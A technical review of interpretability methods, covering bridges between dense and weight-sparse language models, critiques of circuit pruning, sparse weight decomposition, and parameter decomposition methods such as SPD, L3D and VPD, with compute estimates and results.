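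Training is harder to speed up because only two of its three matrix multiplications, the forward pass and the gradient for the activations, use the sparse weights. The third, the gradient for the weights, multiplies two dense activation matrices, and the full result is needed to determine which weights should become nonzero. Even if the other two multiplications took no time, this one would limit the speedup to about a factor of three. The optimizer's statistics also stay dense, and because the weights become sparse gradually, there are few zeros to skip early in training.

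Sparse weights and hybrid passes each multiply the compute needed for training. If a bridged model needs as many tokens as a sparse model trained alone, training the sparse side of a 4-block pair takes an estimated 550 to 5,500 times as much compute as training a dense model of the same ability. For 32 blocks, the range is about 3,000 to 34,000 times. In the experiments so far, sparse weights were the larger factor because the bridged models had only four layers. Hybrid passes would catch up in deeper models because their factor grows with depth, while the factor for sparse weights doesn't directly depend on it.

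### Steering the dense model through a bridge

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel's activation in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense one. They found a circuit for a task in the sparse model, then hand-picked a channel that seemed to represent a feature of interest. They measured how much the channel's activation differs between two versions of a prompt, and multiplied the difference by that channel's row in the bridge to get a change to the dense model's activations. They also rescaled the bridge, because it works on the raw residual stream while the channels they edited come after normalization.

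Suppose the channel is 3 in a double-quoted string and −2 in a single-quoted one, a difference of −5. If its row in the bridge starts with (0.2, −0.1), the program adds (−1, 0.5) to the first two numbers of the dense activation. A strength setting between 0 and 1 scales the whole change.

The first experiment used the quote task, with a four-layer dense model and a four-layer sparse model. The channel carried the quote type into the sparse model's last attention sublayer. The prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the researchers steered the channel towards its value for a single-quoted one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

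In the second experiment, the same dense model had to predict a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". A second sparse model, bridged to the same dense one, had a channel before its last MLP that was strongly negative throughout lines starting with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. Steering this channel on a "return True" prompt made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, though the effect was weaker than in the first experiment. Gao and colleagues describe this result as consistent with a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

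Both results suggest that a readable channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that the dense model uses. They are weaker evidence that the two models share a circuit, because changing a direction that carries the quote type will change the closing quote whatever mechanism writes or reads that direction. Results from two hand-picked channels are also little evidence about the other channels, and Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary.

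### Doubts about the pruned circuits

The choice of channels depended on circuits found by pruning, and pruning can produce circuits that the full model doesn't use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post written as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, presents evidence for this from two-layer sparse models trained on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks and a less consistent advantage on the third, so the main result of the OpenAI paper mostly held up.

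The author then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the model had to continue with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "she" or "he" as the continuation, needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but there was no reason to expect the full model to contain any circuit for it.

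Circuits for sensible tasks also differed from the full model. In one circuit, the attention head attended evenly to all tokens, whereas in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because it kept only channels that respond to names but not to other words. Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One separated questions from other sentences in the pruned model but not in the full one.

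The most worrying test used prompts with two people, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The two people always had opposite genders in the prompts used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by finding the first person's gender or by reversing the second person's. The full model got 81% of prompts right when both people had the same gender, so it must have been using the first person's gender. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss. Many of those 77 found only the circuit that reverses the second person's gender, which fails on nearly all same-gender prompts.

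One likely cause is normalization. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalization scales it back up, so a small contribution from a few remaining nodes can have a large effect on the prediction. With the scales fixed at their full-model values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Results on same-gender prompts then improved in the larger of two models but worsened in the smaller one, so normalization can't be the whole explanation.

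The author says the results count against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights. The author set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, because zeros gave smaller circuits, but later wondered whether averages would have been more faithful. One commenter had generally found the opposite, with averages giving smaller circuits. Another suggested letting an adversary choose which removed nodes to switch back on, so that a circuit can't depend on errors that happen to cancel.

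Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail the strictest tests of faithfulness, but they offer two other checks. First, removing only the circuit's nodes badly damages performance on the task, so the full model needs them. Second, they used a circuit to predict a mistake. The sparse model's circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, which should make the signal too weak when the list is very long. The unpruned model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The confirmed prediction is stronger evidence than a low task loss because it concerns the full model's behavior on inputs not used in pruning, but it covers only one circuit.

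Circuit size is also a doubtful measure when models differ in how many weights they have. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares vision transformers before and after pruning most of their weights. The pruned models' circuits had far fewer weights, but only because the models did. The circuits used at least as large a share of their model's weights as before pruning. These models were pruned after training, so the result may not hold for models trained with sparse weights from the start.

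The bridge losses don't depend on pruning, since the hybrid passes run through the whole sparse model. If pruning picks the wrong circuit, the bridges may still be accurate, but the researcher will misread what the sparse model's channels do.

### Bridging only a narrow set of tasks

In a short summary of their work, Gao and colleagues say their main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. They don't expect their method to explain a leading model in full. OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), lists extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way around the inefficiency of sparse training.

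To make this practical for a leading model, the paper proposes training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of texts, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal pursuit. The sparse model could be smaller because it would have less to learn, and would probably need far fewer training tokens.

The number of passes per token would stay the same, though. With a bridge at every sublayer of a 96-block dense model, summing over all crossings takes an estimated 194 full-pass equivalents per token in the dense model alone. A narrow run on 100 million tokens would need as much dense-model computation as ordinary forward passes on 19 billion tokens. That is large but feasible, and sampling the crossings would reduce it to the equivalent of about 200 million tokens.

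Training on narrow data also makes it easier for a model to learn the wrong mechanism. The pronoun circuits that reversed the second person's gender fitted all their pruning data but failed on examples just outside it. Similarly, a sparse model bridged only on examples of refusal could match the dense model on those examples through a mechanism that fails on other text. The hybrid passes would rule out some of these mechanisms because they compare the models at every layer, but they make that comparison only on the chosen texts.

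### Splitting the dense weights directly

Another way to get sparse connections is to rewrite the dense model's own weight matrices, with no second model to train. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. They choose these to

minimize the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together,

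where h is an input that the matrix receives on real text. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit, which reads a few input channels and writes to a few output channels. The program fixes one matrix and solves for the other, keeps the largest entries, then swaps their roles and repeats.

This is a local loss, and the fit needs very little data. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, replacing one MLP matrix at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 16,384 tokens, raised next-token loss by 0.0009 at 50% sparsity and by 0.008 at 75%. Transcoders and a variant of parameter decomposition trained on a local loss needed around a million tokens to match the result at 50% sparsity. The original parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues, which trains on the KL divergence of the output, never reached the same accuracy on this matrix. Yan and colleagues found a similar reduction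 in data on single matrices of larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B.

On four standard tasks in GPT-2, circuits made of the new units also needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to reach the same accuracy. Two controls tested whether sparsity was responsible by splitting the same matrix exactly into dense factors in different ways. Circuits built from these dense factors needed more connections, so splitting a matrix is not enough by itself.

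When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once, the errors built up and the next-token loss reached 3.90. They then fine-tuned only the nonzero entries on next-token loss and compared the result with a weight-sparse model trained from scratch.

| GPT-2 small, 26.8 million nonzero weights | Tokens | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| Split matrices | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
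| Split matrices, fine-tuned | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Weight-sparse model trained from scratch | 2.88 billion | 3.45 |

The fine-tune inserts all the replacements in the same pass, so each step takes one forward and one backward pass however many layers the model has. It also trains on few tokens, so it uses far less compute than bridging. The fine-tuned model's circuits also worked on all four tasks, whereas removing the from-scratch model's circuits did little or no harm on two of them.

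Both models in the comparison have about 32% of their weights nonzero, so it doesn't show weight-sparse models at their best. The sparsest models of Gao and colleagues have 0.1% nonzero, and their clearest circuits depend on having very few connections. The fine-tune also lacks a safeguard that bridges provide, because its loss depends only on next-token prediction. Nothing ties its intermediate activations to those of the original GPT-2, so the matrices can learn to correct one another's errors, as transcoders did when trained together. Replacing a single matrix avoids this problem because the rest of the model is unchanged.

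The units are sometimes hard to interpret. In a circuit for comparing years, Yan and colleagues examined six highly ranked units and judged that four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. They also found that units feeding into an MLP's nonlinear function often affect one another, and warned against assuming that each one is independent or has a single meaning.

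## Parameter decomposition with one layer masked at a time

Yan and colleagues split a weight matrix into units with few connections. Parameter decomposition also splits the weights, but into parts that are each needed on few inputs. The parts must sum to the original weights, and a few of them should be enough to produce the model's output on any one input. For example, the part of a language model's weights that stores the fact that the sky is blue matters for a text about the sky, but a researcher should be able to remove it on a text about tax law without changing the predictions. Checking this takes an intervened pass, and a model has many parts to check.

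### Components as large as the whole model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and writes it as a sum of components, each a list of the same length, so one component can cover several layers. Training has three goals: the components should sum to the original weights, the network should need few of them on each input, and each should be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank.

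A training step begins with a clean forward pass. The method then uses backward passes to compute the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and estimates from this gradient how much each component contributes. It sums the k components with the highest estimated contributions, runs the network again with only these summed weights, and trains them to reproduce the clean output. In some experiments, the second run also had to reproduce hidden activations, to limit the alternative-pathway problem.

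Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. Braun and colleagues estimate that storing all the components of a network with N weights takes roughly N² numbers in the worst case. Splitting a small language model with 28 million weights in its blocks into 10,000 components would require storing an estimated 280 billion numbers.

The attributions would also take a lot of compute, because they need one backward pass for each number in the network's output. That is manageable for a toy network with 100 outputs, but a language model with 50,000 possible tokens would need 50,000. Braun and colleagues suggest that random sampling could reduce the number to one, much as sampling a token does for the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence.

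APD was tested only on toy models, small networks for which researchers have a good idea of the right decomposition in advance. It found the expected parts with a small error, but only after extensive tuning. The results depended heavily on k, and for a real model nobody would know the right value.

### Rank-one subcomponents and random masks

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey dealt with the memory problem in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) by making the parts much smaller. They split each weight matrix W separately into rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

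W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each subcomponent multiplies u by the dot product of its input with v. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, because a network can fit more mechanisms into a matrix than the matrix has dimensions. A mechanism that needs a higher rank or several layers must be assembled afterwards from subcomponents that tend to be active together.

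SPD also replaces the attributions and the fixed k with a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent on each input. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, doesn't change the output, and 1 means that it has to stay. Measuring g directly would take far too many passes, so SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict g from v · a, where a is the matrix's input in the clean pass.

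To test the predictions, the program draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r.

Suppose a 2-by-2 matrix has two subcomponents, one that doubles the first input number and one that copies the second. An input of (3, 4) gives an output of (6, 4). The predicted importances are 1 and 0.2, and the random draws are 0.7 and 0.5. The first mask is 1 + 0 × 0.7 = 1, as it would be for any draw. The second is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the output becomes (6, 2.4).

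If the later layers don't use the second number, the predictions stay the same, and a penalty on importance can push the importance of 0.2 towards zero. If the later layers do use it, the predictions change and the KL divergence rises. The gradient of the divergence then pushes the importance up, because with this draw, raising the importance by 0.1 raises the mask by 0.05.

Training combines four losses. Write W′ for a matrix rebuilt from its masked subcomponents, f(x | …) for the network's output with the listed matrices, and D for the divergence between two outputs. With one draw of masks per step, which SPD's authors found sufficient, the losses are

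faithfulness loss = (1/N) · Σₗ ‖Wˡ − Σ_c u_cˡ(v_cˡ)ᵀ‖²,

importance loss = Σₗ Σ_c |g_cˡ|ᵖ,

all-masked loss = D(f(x | W′¹, …, W′ᴸ), f(x | W¹, …, Wᴸ)),

layerwise loss = (1/L) · Σₗ D(f(x | W¹, …, W′ˡ, …, Wᴸ), f(x | W¹, …, Wᴸ)).

Here N is the number of weights, L is the number of weight matrices, and p sets the shape of the penalty. The faithfulness loss compares two sets of weights, so it needs no pass through the network. The importance loss needs only the clean pass. Without the importance loss, training could set every importance to 1, which would keep every mask at 1, and the decomposition would explain nothing.

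### Masking one matrix at a time

The all-masked loss takes a single intervened pass, but its signal is noisy because it randomly masks every subcomponent at once. Suppose a network has 24 matrices and masking each one changes the loss by an independent random amount of similar size. The effect of one matrix is then mixed with the effects of the 23 others, whose combined standard deviation is about √23 ≈ 4.8 times as large. Averaging over many mask draws would reduce this noise, but each draw takes another pass.

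The layerwise loss removes this noise by masking one matrix and leaving the others at their original values. Any change in the output must then come from that matrix. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* says the extra loss should have little effect on the best solution, because masking one matrix is a special case of masking them all, in which every random draw for the other matrices equals 1.

Masking one matrix at a time can't replace the all-masked loss. If two matrices can each supply the same fact, masking either one leaves the output unchanged, so both importances can fall to zero even though masking both matrices would remove the fact. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training with both losses worked better than training with either alone, because the two cover more varied combinations.

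With S draws of masks, the layerwise loss takes L × S intervened passes per step. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026 has 4 blocks with 6 matrices each, four in attention and two in the MLP, so one draw would take 24 passes if each started from the tokens. If each pass instead starts from activations saved at its block's input, the total is 6 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 60 block evaluations, equivalent to an estimated 15 full passes. The backward passes run through frozen weights and add the equivalent of another 15.

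SPD's pseudocode requires more compute than this. It starts every pass from the input and rebuilds the unmasked matrices from their subcomponents instead of using the original weights. Every pass then has to compute gradients for all the subcomponents, which raises the layerwise total from 30 full-pass equivalents to an estimated 72.

### Toy models with known answers

The extra computation hardly mattered in SPD's own experiments, because the deepest network had only six decomposed matrices. The simplest toy model compresses 5 inputs, few of them active at a time, into 2 numbers and then reconstructs them. A larger version compresses 40 inputs into 10 numbers. The right decomposition has one part per input. SPD's subcomponents matched the directions of the true parts to three decimal places and their lengths to within about 1%, whereas APD's components were 7% to 11% too short.

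A second test added a matrix in the middle that copies its input unchanged. A transcoder could split such a matrix into more and more specialised features, one for each kind of input. SPD's subcomponents must sum to the original matrix, which limits this splitting. SPD found exactly as many subcomponents as the matrix has dimensions, while APD failed on this model.

In a harder model, 50 neurons compute 100 functions, so each neuron must help compute several. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It split the matrix leading out of them into 50 subcomponents that were active together and so effectively form one large part. APD split this second matrix into about 100 parts, which the SPD paper suggests was a mistake caused by a poor choice of k.

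SPD also worked when the neurons were spread over two or three layers, while APD struggled beyond two. Results on these deeper models varied with the random seed. The strength of the importance penalty also mattered. In the 50-neuron model, a weak penalty left several subcomponents active for the same input, while a strong one pushed the importances of necessary subcomponents well below 1 and damaged the output. The researchers could recognise both failures because they already had a good idea of what the decomposition should be.

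### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. The same word can matter at one position in a text and not at another, so they added a small attention network to help predict causal importance. At 1,024 tokens, this slowed training on a toy task from 9 steps per second to 6.

The toy task was to find an earlier copy of the last token and predict the token after it. A two-layer transformer without MLPs solves this in two steps. SPD recovered both steps, using a single subcomponent in every matrix except the last value matrix, where it used 11. The masked model's output was almost identical to the original's (KL divergence 0.0001). Attention patterns in the first layer differed more (KL divergence 0.385), though most positions in that layer are irrelevant to the task.

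The experiments on GPT-2 small used only two short sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". A layerwise loss on them would take little compute even if a researcher decomposed all 72 matrices in the model's blocks.

Most of the model's weights have no role in processing only two sentences, so training can fill the unused subcomponents with a new mechanism, such as a few directions in the last layer that write "golf" straight to the output. The result would be sparse and accurate but would not explain how GPT-2 recalls the fact. Christensen and Smith therefore added partial losses, which mask a random subset of the decomposed layers and leave the rest of the model unchanged. A shortcut that depends on masked weights in one layer then fails whenever that layer keeps its original weights. They weighted the partial losses 100 times as heavily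 as the layerwise and all-masked losses.

The decomposition used 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences. In the first block's MLP, two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model sharply lowered the probability of the correct sport and had little effect on other facts. After the golf edit, the model still completed a prompt about golf's most famous athlete with "Tiger Woods", so the edit removed the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete.

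These edits were made in the original weights, so they are good evidence that the directions matter for the two facts, but they are weak evidence about the rest of GPT-2. Bushnaq and colleagues later described this work as applying SPD to a single layer of the model. Christensen and Smith did edit a single layer, but they compute their partial losses by choosing among several decomposed layers, which suggests that they decomposed more than one.

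### One pass with a random subset of matrices

Bushnaq and colleagues later replaced the all-masked and layerwise losses with a single subset loss. At every position in every text, the program draws a number between 1 and L, picks that many matrices at random, and masks only those. All positions share one intervened pass, because the program can apply different masks at different positions.

The subset loss takes about 4 full-pass equivalents per step at any depth: one for the clean pass, one for the masked pass and two for the backward pass, which has to train subcomponents throughout the network. Reusing saved activations doesn't shorten the masked pass, because in a batch of any size some position will have a mask in the first matrix. The estimates below assume that each block has six matrices and that a masked matrix takes as much compute as an original one.

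| Blocks | Matrices | Layerwise loss, forward passes from the tokens | Layerwise loss, forward, from saved activations | Whole step, all-masked and layerwise losses | Whole step, subset loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 15 | 34 | 4 |
| 32 | 192 | 192 | 99 | 202 | 4 |
| 96 | 576 | 576 | 291 | 586 | 4 |

In practice, masked matrices take more computation than unmasked ones. The 4-block model has 28 million weights in its blocks, but its 38,912 subcomponents contain between 60 and 149 million numbers, depending on how many belong to the larger MLP matrices. Running every matrix through its subcomponents therefore takes 2 to 5 times as much computation as a clean pass. With this included, the subset loss reduces computation by a factor of about 4 to 6 at 4 blocks, instead of 8.5, and this factor still grows with depth.

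The subset loss also covers far more combinations. 24 matrices have about 16.8 million possible subsets, and the two older losses together use only 25 of them: the 24 single matrices and the full set. When two matrices can each supply the same fact, about 35% of draws mask both and another 35% mask exactly one, assuming that the number of masked matrices is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 24.

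This loss is noisier than the layerwise loss, though. When a given matrix is masked, about 15 of the other 23 are masked too, on average. If the effects of masking are independent, as assumed earlier, the combined effect of those other matrices has a standard deviation about 3.9 times that of the given matrix, which is only slightly better than the 4.8 times for the all-masked loss. Small subsets give a clearer signal but are rare. In a text of 512 tokens, only about 21 positions have a single masked matrix. Even at those positions, attention brings in information from earlier positions where other matrices are masked, so the loss almost never measures the effect of one matrix alone.

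Sampling one matrix per step, as the random-layer estimator does, would avoid this interference for a similar amount of computation, but it would never test combinations across matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues chose to test combinations despite the interference. But random masks rarely hit the worst combinations and were not enough for language models, so the 2026 method adds adversarially chosen masks.

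### Gradients in place of masked passes

L3D, the method introduced in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025), avoids masked passes by decomposing gradients instead of weights. If a direction in the weights matters for an input, a small step along it should change the output, and the gradient shows this without an intervened pass.

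As with the quadratic estimate, comparing the model's output with itself gives a gradient of zero. The program therefore compares each output with that of another input, picked at random. A backward pass gives the gradient G of the divergence between the two outputs with respect to the weights. L3D then trains two matrices to reconstruct it:

G ≈ V_out · top-k(V_in · G).

V_in turns the gradient into a score for each learned direction, called a subnetwork. The program keeps the largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and V_out turns the remaining scores back into a gradient. This resembles an SAE applied to gradients instead of activations.

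For a whole model, a step takes one forward and one backward pass, or an estimated 3 full-pass equivalents at any depth. It needs a lot of memory because each input has its own gradient, with one entry for every weight being decomposed. With 28 million weights and a batch of 64 inputs, the gradients alone contain 1.8 billion numbers. Low-rank subnetworks make V_in and V_out smaller, but Chrisman and colleagues still decomposed only one block of each real model to save memory and computation.

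| Target | Subnetworks | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model with 5 inputs squeezed into 2 numbers | 5 | 19% |
| Toy model that mixes 10 inputs through 5 neurons | 10 | 6.4% |
| Toy model that squares 5 inputs, with 4 hidden layers | 5 | 32% |
| One attention block of an 8-million-weight story model | 100 | 40% |
| One block of MobileNetV3-small, an image model | 100 | 23% |

In each of these toy models, the subnetworks matched the individual inputs even when the error was high. Part of the error arose because Chrisman and colleagues kept only the top 10% of scores in every experiment, which for five subnetworks means an average of half a subnetwork per input.

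Most of the story model's subnetworks seemed to have a recognisable role. One affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank". The image model's subnetworks were harder to interpret despite the lower error, and 40% of them were never used. Chrisman and colleagues ran both experiments with little compute or tuning and judged the results mainly by looking at examples.

A gradient describes only small changes to the weights, and large changes can have different effects. Suppose an attention head puts 99.9% of its attention on the right token. A small change to its weights has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, yet removing the weights would destroy the behaviour. In the squaring model, small and large steps along a subnetwork mostly affected the same inputs, and only very large steps affected others. This is encouraging, but the network has only four hidden layers of ten neurons.

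L3D also doesn't require the parts to add up to the original weights. Its subnetworks are directions in which the model is sensitive, and a researcher intervenes by moving the weights along one of them. SPD uses its extra passes to test directly, with masks, what happens when a part is missing.

### A local loss for every matrix

The local loss that Cao and colleagues use also trains rank-one components. With g equal to 1 for active components and 0 for the rest, it is

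local loss = ‖Wa − Σ_c g_c u_c(v_c · a)‖².

An SAE-like encoder chooses which components are active, and the same choice must also work for reconstructing the residual stream, which ties every component to a feature in the activations. One clean pass is enough for all the matrices, so Cao and colleagues could decompose all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small's blocks together, with 442,368 components. SPD's layerwise loss would take an estimated 78 full-pass equivalents per step on this model, counting forward and backward passes.

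One test used a well-studied circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the other name. Without training on this task, the method found components for the known steps, including the detection of repeated names. Removing one pair of components from the weights of a later-layer attention head largely suppressed the attention pattern it contributes to the circuit. Some components were coarser than the known mechanism. For example, one covered any token that follows a name, while the circuit needs the token after "John".

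The drawback is a weaker guarantee that the components sum to the original weights and remain removable in different combinations. Cao and colleagues left out the losses that train for these properties because they had mixed or negative effects in their tests. The components were still useful for editing. On one attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B, removing the components linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

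## Parameter decomposition with adversarial masks

Bushnaq and colleagues kept the requirement that Cao and colleagues dropped and made it stricter. Their 2026 method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), uses the same rank-one subcomponents, predicted importances and random masks as SPD, and adds masks optimized to do as much damage as possible.

### Low average error and ruinous masks

SPD draws a random number for each subcomponent to set its mask, which can fall anywhere from 0 to 1 if the subcomponent is unimportant. Training with random masks alone was enough for many toy models, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that on language models it left some permitted masks that made the output worse than random guessing.

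Random draws miss these masks because the subcomponents' effects mostly cancel. Suppose 10,000 unimportant subcomponents each change one output value by 0.01, half upward and half downward. With every mask value at 1, the changes cancel exactly. Random masks leave a typical error of about 0.3. A mask that keeps the 5,000 upward changes and removes the downward ones produces an error of 50, but a random draw has practically no chance of coming close to that.

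The average of a random mask also stays near the middle of the range. With 10,000 draws, it almost always lies between 0.49 and 0.51, so training hardly ever covers the case in which nearly all the unimportant subcomponents are removed. Researchers assume this case when they explain an output by the important subcomponents alone. A control run without the adversarial loss did much worse than the main run when the values of r were small.

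Unimportant components must be removable in any combination, because otherwise a lookup table could pass as a decomposition. In an extreme case, a decomposition could have one component per training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text and marked as unimportant on all others. Keeping only the important component would give the right output on every training text, even though the components are unrelated to how the model works. This decomposition fails once other components can be switched back on, because each of them changes the output. The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations, since two sets of subcomponents that each explain a different text should together still work on both.

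### Searching for the worst mask

With y for the clean predictions and ŷ(r) for the predictions under the masks that r produces, the new loss is

adversarial loss = max over r of KL(y, ŷ(r)).

No program can try every r, so VPD uses projected gradient ascent. It runs a masked pass, backpropagates the KL divergence to r, and moves each value in the direction that increases the divergence. It then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. Training then changes the subcomponents and the predicted importances to reduce the divergence under these masks.

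Each search step takes one intervened forward pass and one backward pass. The subcomponents stay fixed during the search, so the backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass, and each step takes an estimated 2 full-pass equivalents. A new 20-step search for every batch would add about 40 full-pass equivalents.

The search can also remove whatever the subcomponents fail to capture. VPD treats the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents as an extra part whose importance is always 0. If this remainder performed useful computation, an adversarial mask could remove it and damage the output. The loss therefore favors moving that computation into the subcomponents.

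Another new loss needs no passes. A single subcomponent, which is a rank-one matrix, can serve two unrelated functions on different texts. The ordinary importance penalty doesn't favor splitting it, so Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number n of positions where a subcomponent matters, roughly as n · log₂(1 + n). One subcomponent that matters at 512 positions adds about 4,609 to this penalty, while two that matter at 256 positions each add about 4,099 in total.

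### Masks that persist between batches

To avoid a long search for every batch, VPD keeps one set of adversarial masks throughout training and updates it 3 times per training step. Two updates come from search steps. The third reuses the gradient from the pass that trains the subcomponents, so it needs no extra pass.

At these settings, the values of r have to persist from one batch to the next. The optimizer's learning rate is 0.01, so the three updates in each training step move a value by roughly 0.03, and crossing from 0 to 1 takes about 33 steps. A search that restarted with each batch would barely leave its starting point. Carrying the values over should work because the subcomponents change slowly, so masks that did damage on one step will usually do damage on the next.

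The program stores a separate r for every subcomponent at each of the 512 positions in each of the 64 texts in a batch, about 1.3 billion values. These values and the optimizer's two running statistics for each would take an estimated 15 GB at 4 bytes per number. The texts change with every batch, which makes it hard to fit a mask to the quirks of any one text.

Bushnaq and colleagues call this scheme "more computationally efficient, but not principled". During training, the persistent masks might get stuck in a region where they do little damage while other masks still do severe damage, and the training loss would not show this. The researchers therefore evaluate with new masks for each batch, take more search steps, and use the same masks for every text in the batch.

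At the end of training, the KL divergence was 0.24 with random masks, 0.57 with the persistent masks and 0.93 with masks found by a new search. The persistent masks were much harsher than random ones, but less harsh than those a new search could find. Part of the difference may arise because the training losses mask only a random subset of the matrices at each position.

### Compute for one training step

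Each training step takes an estimated 11 full-pass equivalents at any depth, counting passes alone: 1 for the clean pass, 3 for the random masks, 4 for the two search steps and 3 for the adversarial pass that trains the subcomponents. This count leaves out two large sources of computation.

A masked pass takes an estimated 5.3 times as much computation in the blocks as a clean pass, because it replaces the original 28 million weights with 121 million numbers in the subcomponents and another 28 million in the remainder.

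The network that predicts causal importance adds even more computation. It is an 8-layer transformer with a residual stream of width 2,048 that reads the inputs to all 24 matrices at once and returns an importance for each of the 38,912 subcomponents. These dimensions imply about 539 million weights, eight times as many as the whole target model. The network runs forward and backward only once per step, because the search for adversarial masks can reuse its predictions.

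| Part of a training step | Passes through the target model | Multiplications per token (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pass | 1 forward | 67 million |
| Random masks | 1 forward, 1 backward | 497 million |
| Two search steps | 2 forward, 2 backward | 752 million |
| Training on the adversarial masks | 1 forward, 1 backward | 497 million |
| Importance network | None | 1,560 million |
| Total | 5 forward, 4 backward | 3,373 million |

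These estimates include converting vectors to probabilities but leave out the products between activations in attention. The importance network accounts for 46% of the computation and the two search steps for 22%. If the program started a new 20-step search for every batch, the total would triple.

The importance network's computation may become a larger problem in deeper models. Bushnaq and colleagues usually make the network between half and twice as deep as the target model. They also make it wider than the target, since it must take in activations from every layer. If both its depth and width had to grow in proportion to the target's depth, its computation would grow with the cube of that depth.

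### More compute than training the target model

The decomposition ran for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each, or 13.1 billion tokens. The target model had trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 1,024 such texts, or 52.4 billion tokens. VPD therefore used a quarter as many tokens, but it needed about 17 times as many multiplications per token as training the target, which took an estimated 201 million.

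By this estimate, decomposing the model took 4.2 times as much compute as training it. Counting only full-pass equivalents would have put the ratio at 0.9. The paper's training details do not include hardware hours. On one H100 running at half its maximum speed, the arithmetic would take an estimated 50 hours, though real runs with many small operations are often slower.

A smaller dictionary would have required less computation. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend no more than about twice as many subcomponents as the model needs, but this run had almost four times as many as it ended up using. Apart from the added computation, the extra subcomponents seem harmless. In a separate comparison, they varied the number available by a factor of eight, and each run used between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders with larger dictionaries, by contrast, used nearly all the extra features, often by splitting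 existing ones.

### Results on the four-layer model

About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at each position: 45 in the first block, 19 in the second, 50 in the third and 92 in the last.

The original model's next-token loss is 2.71. The decomposed model's results exclude the remainder. Compute recovered is the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the decomposed model's loss.

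| Masks | Next-token loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only importances above 0 kept | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importances above 0.1 kept | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importances above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The first row shows only that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights. The third row is more relevant to explaining the model, because it keeps only the roughly 205 subcomponents that supposedly matter. Removing the others raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 21%. Compute recovered falls much more steeply because a model's loss improves very slowly late in training.

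Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures with the 10% recovered by the 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4. The percentages are hard to compare because the target models differ enormously in size and may have been trained past the compute-optimal point to different degrees. The VPD result does look strong given that VPD replaces every matrix in the blocks, while the SAE replaces activations at one layer.

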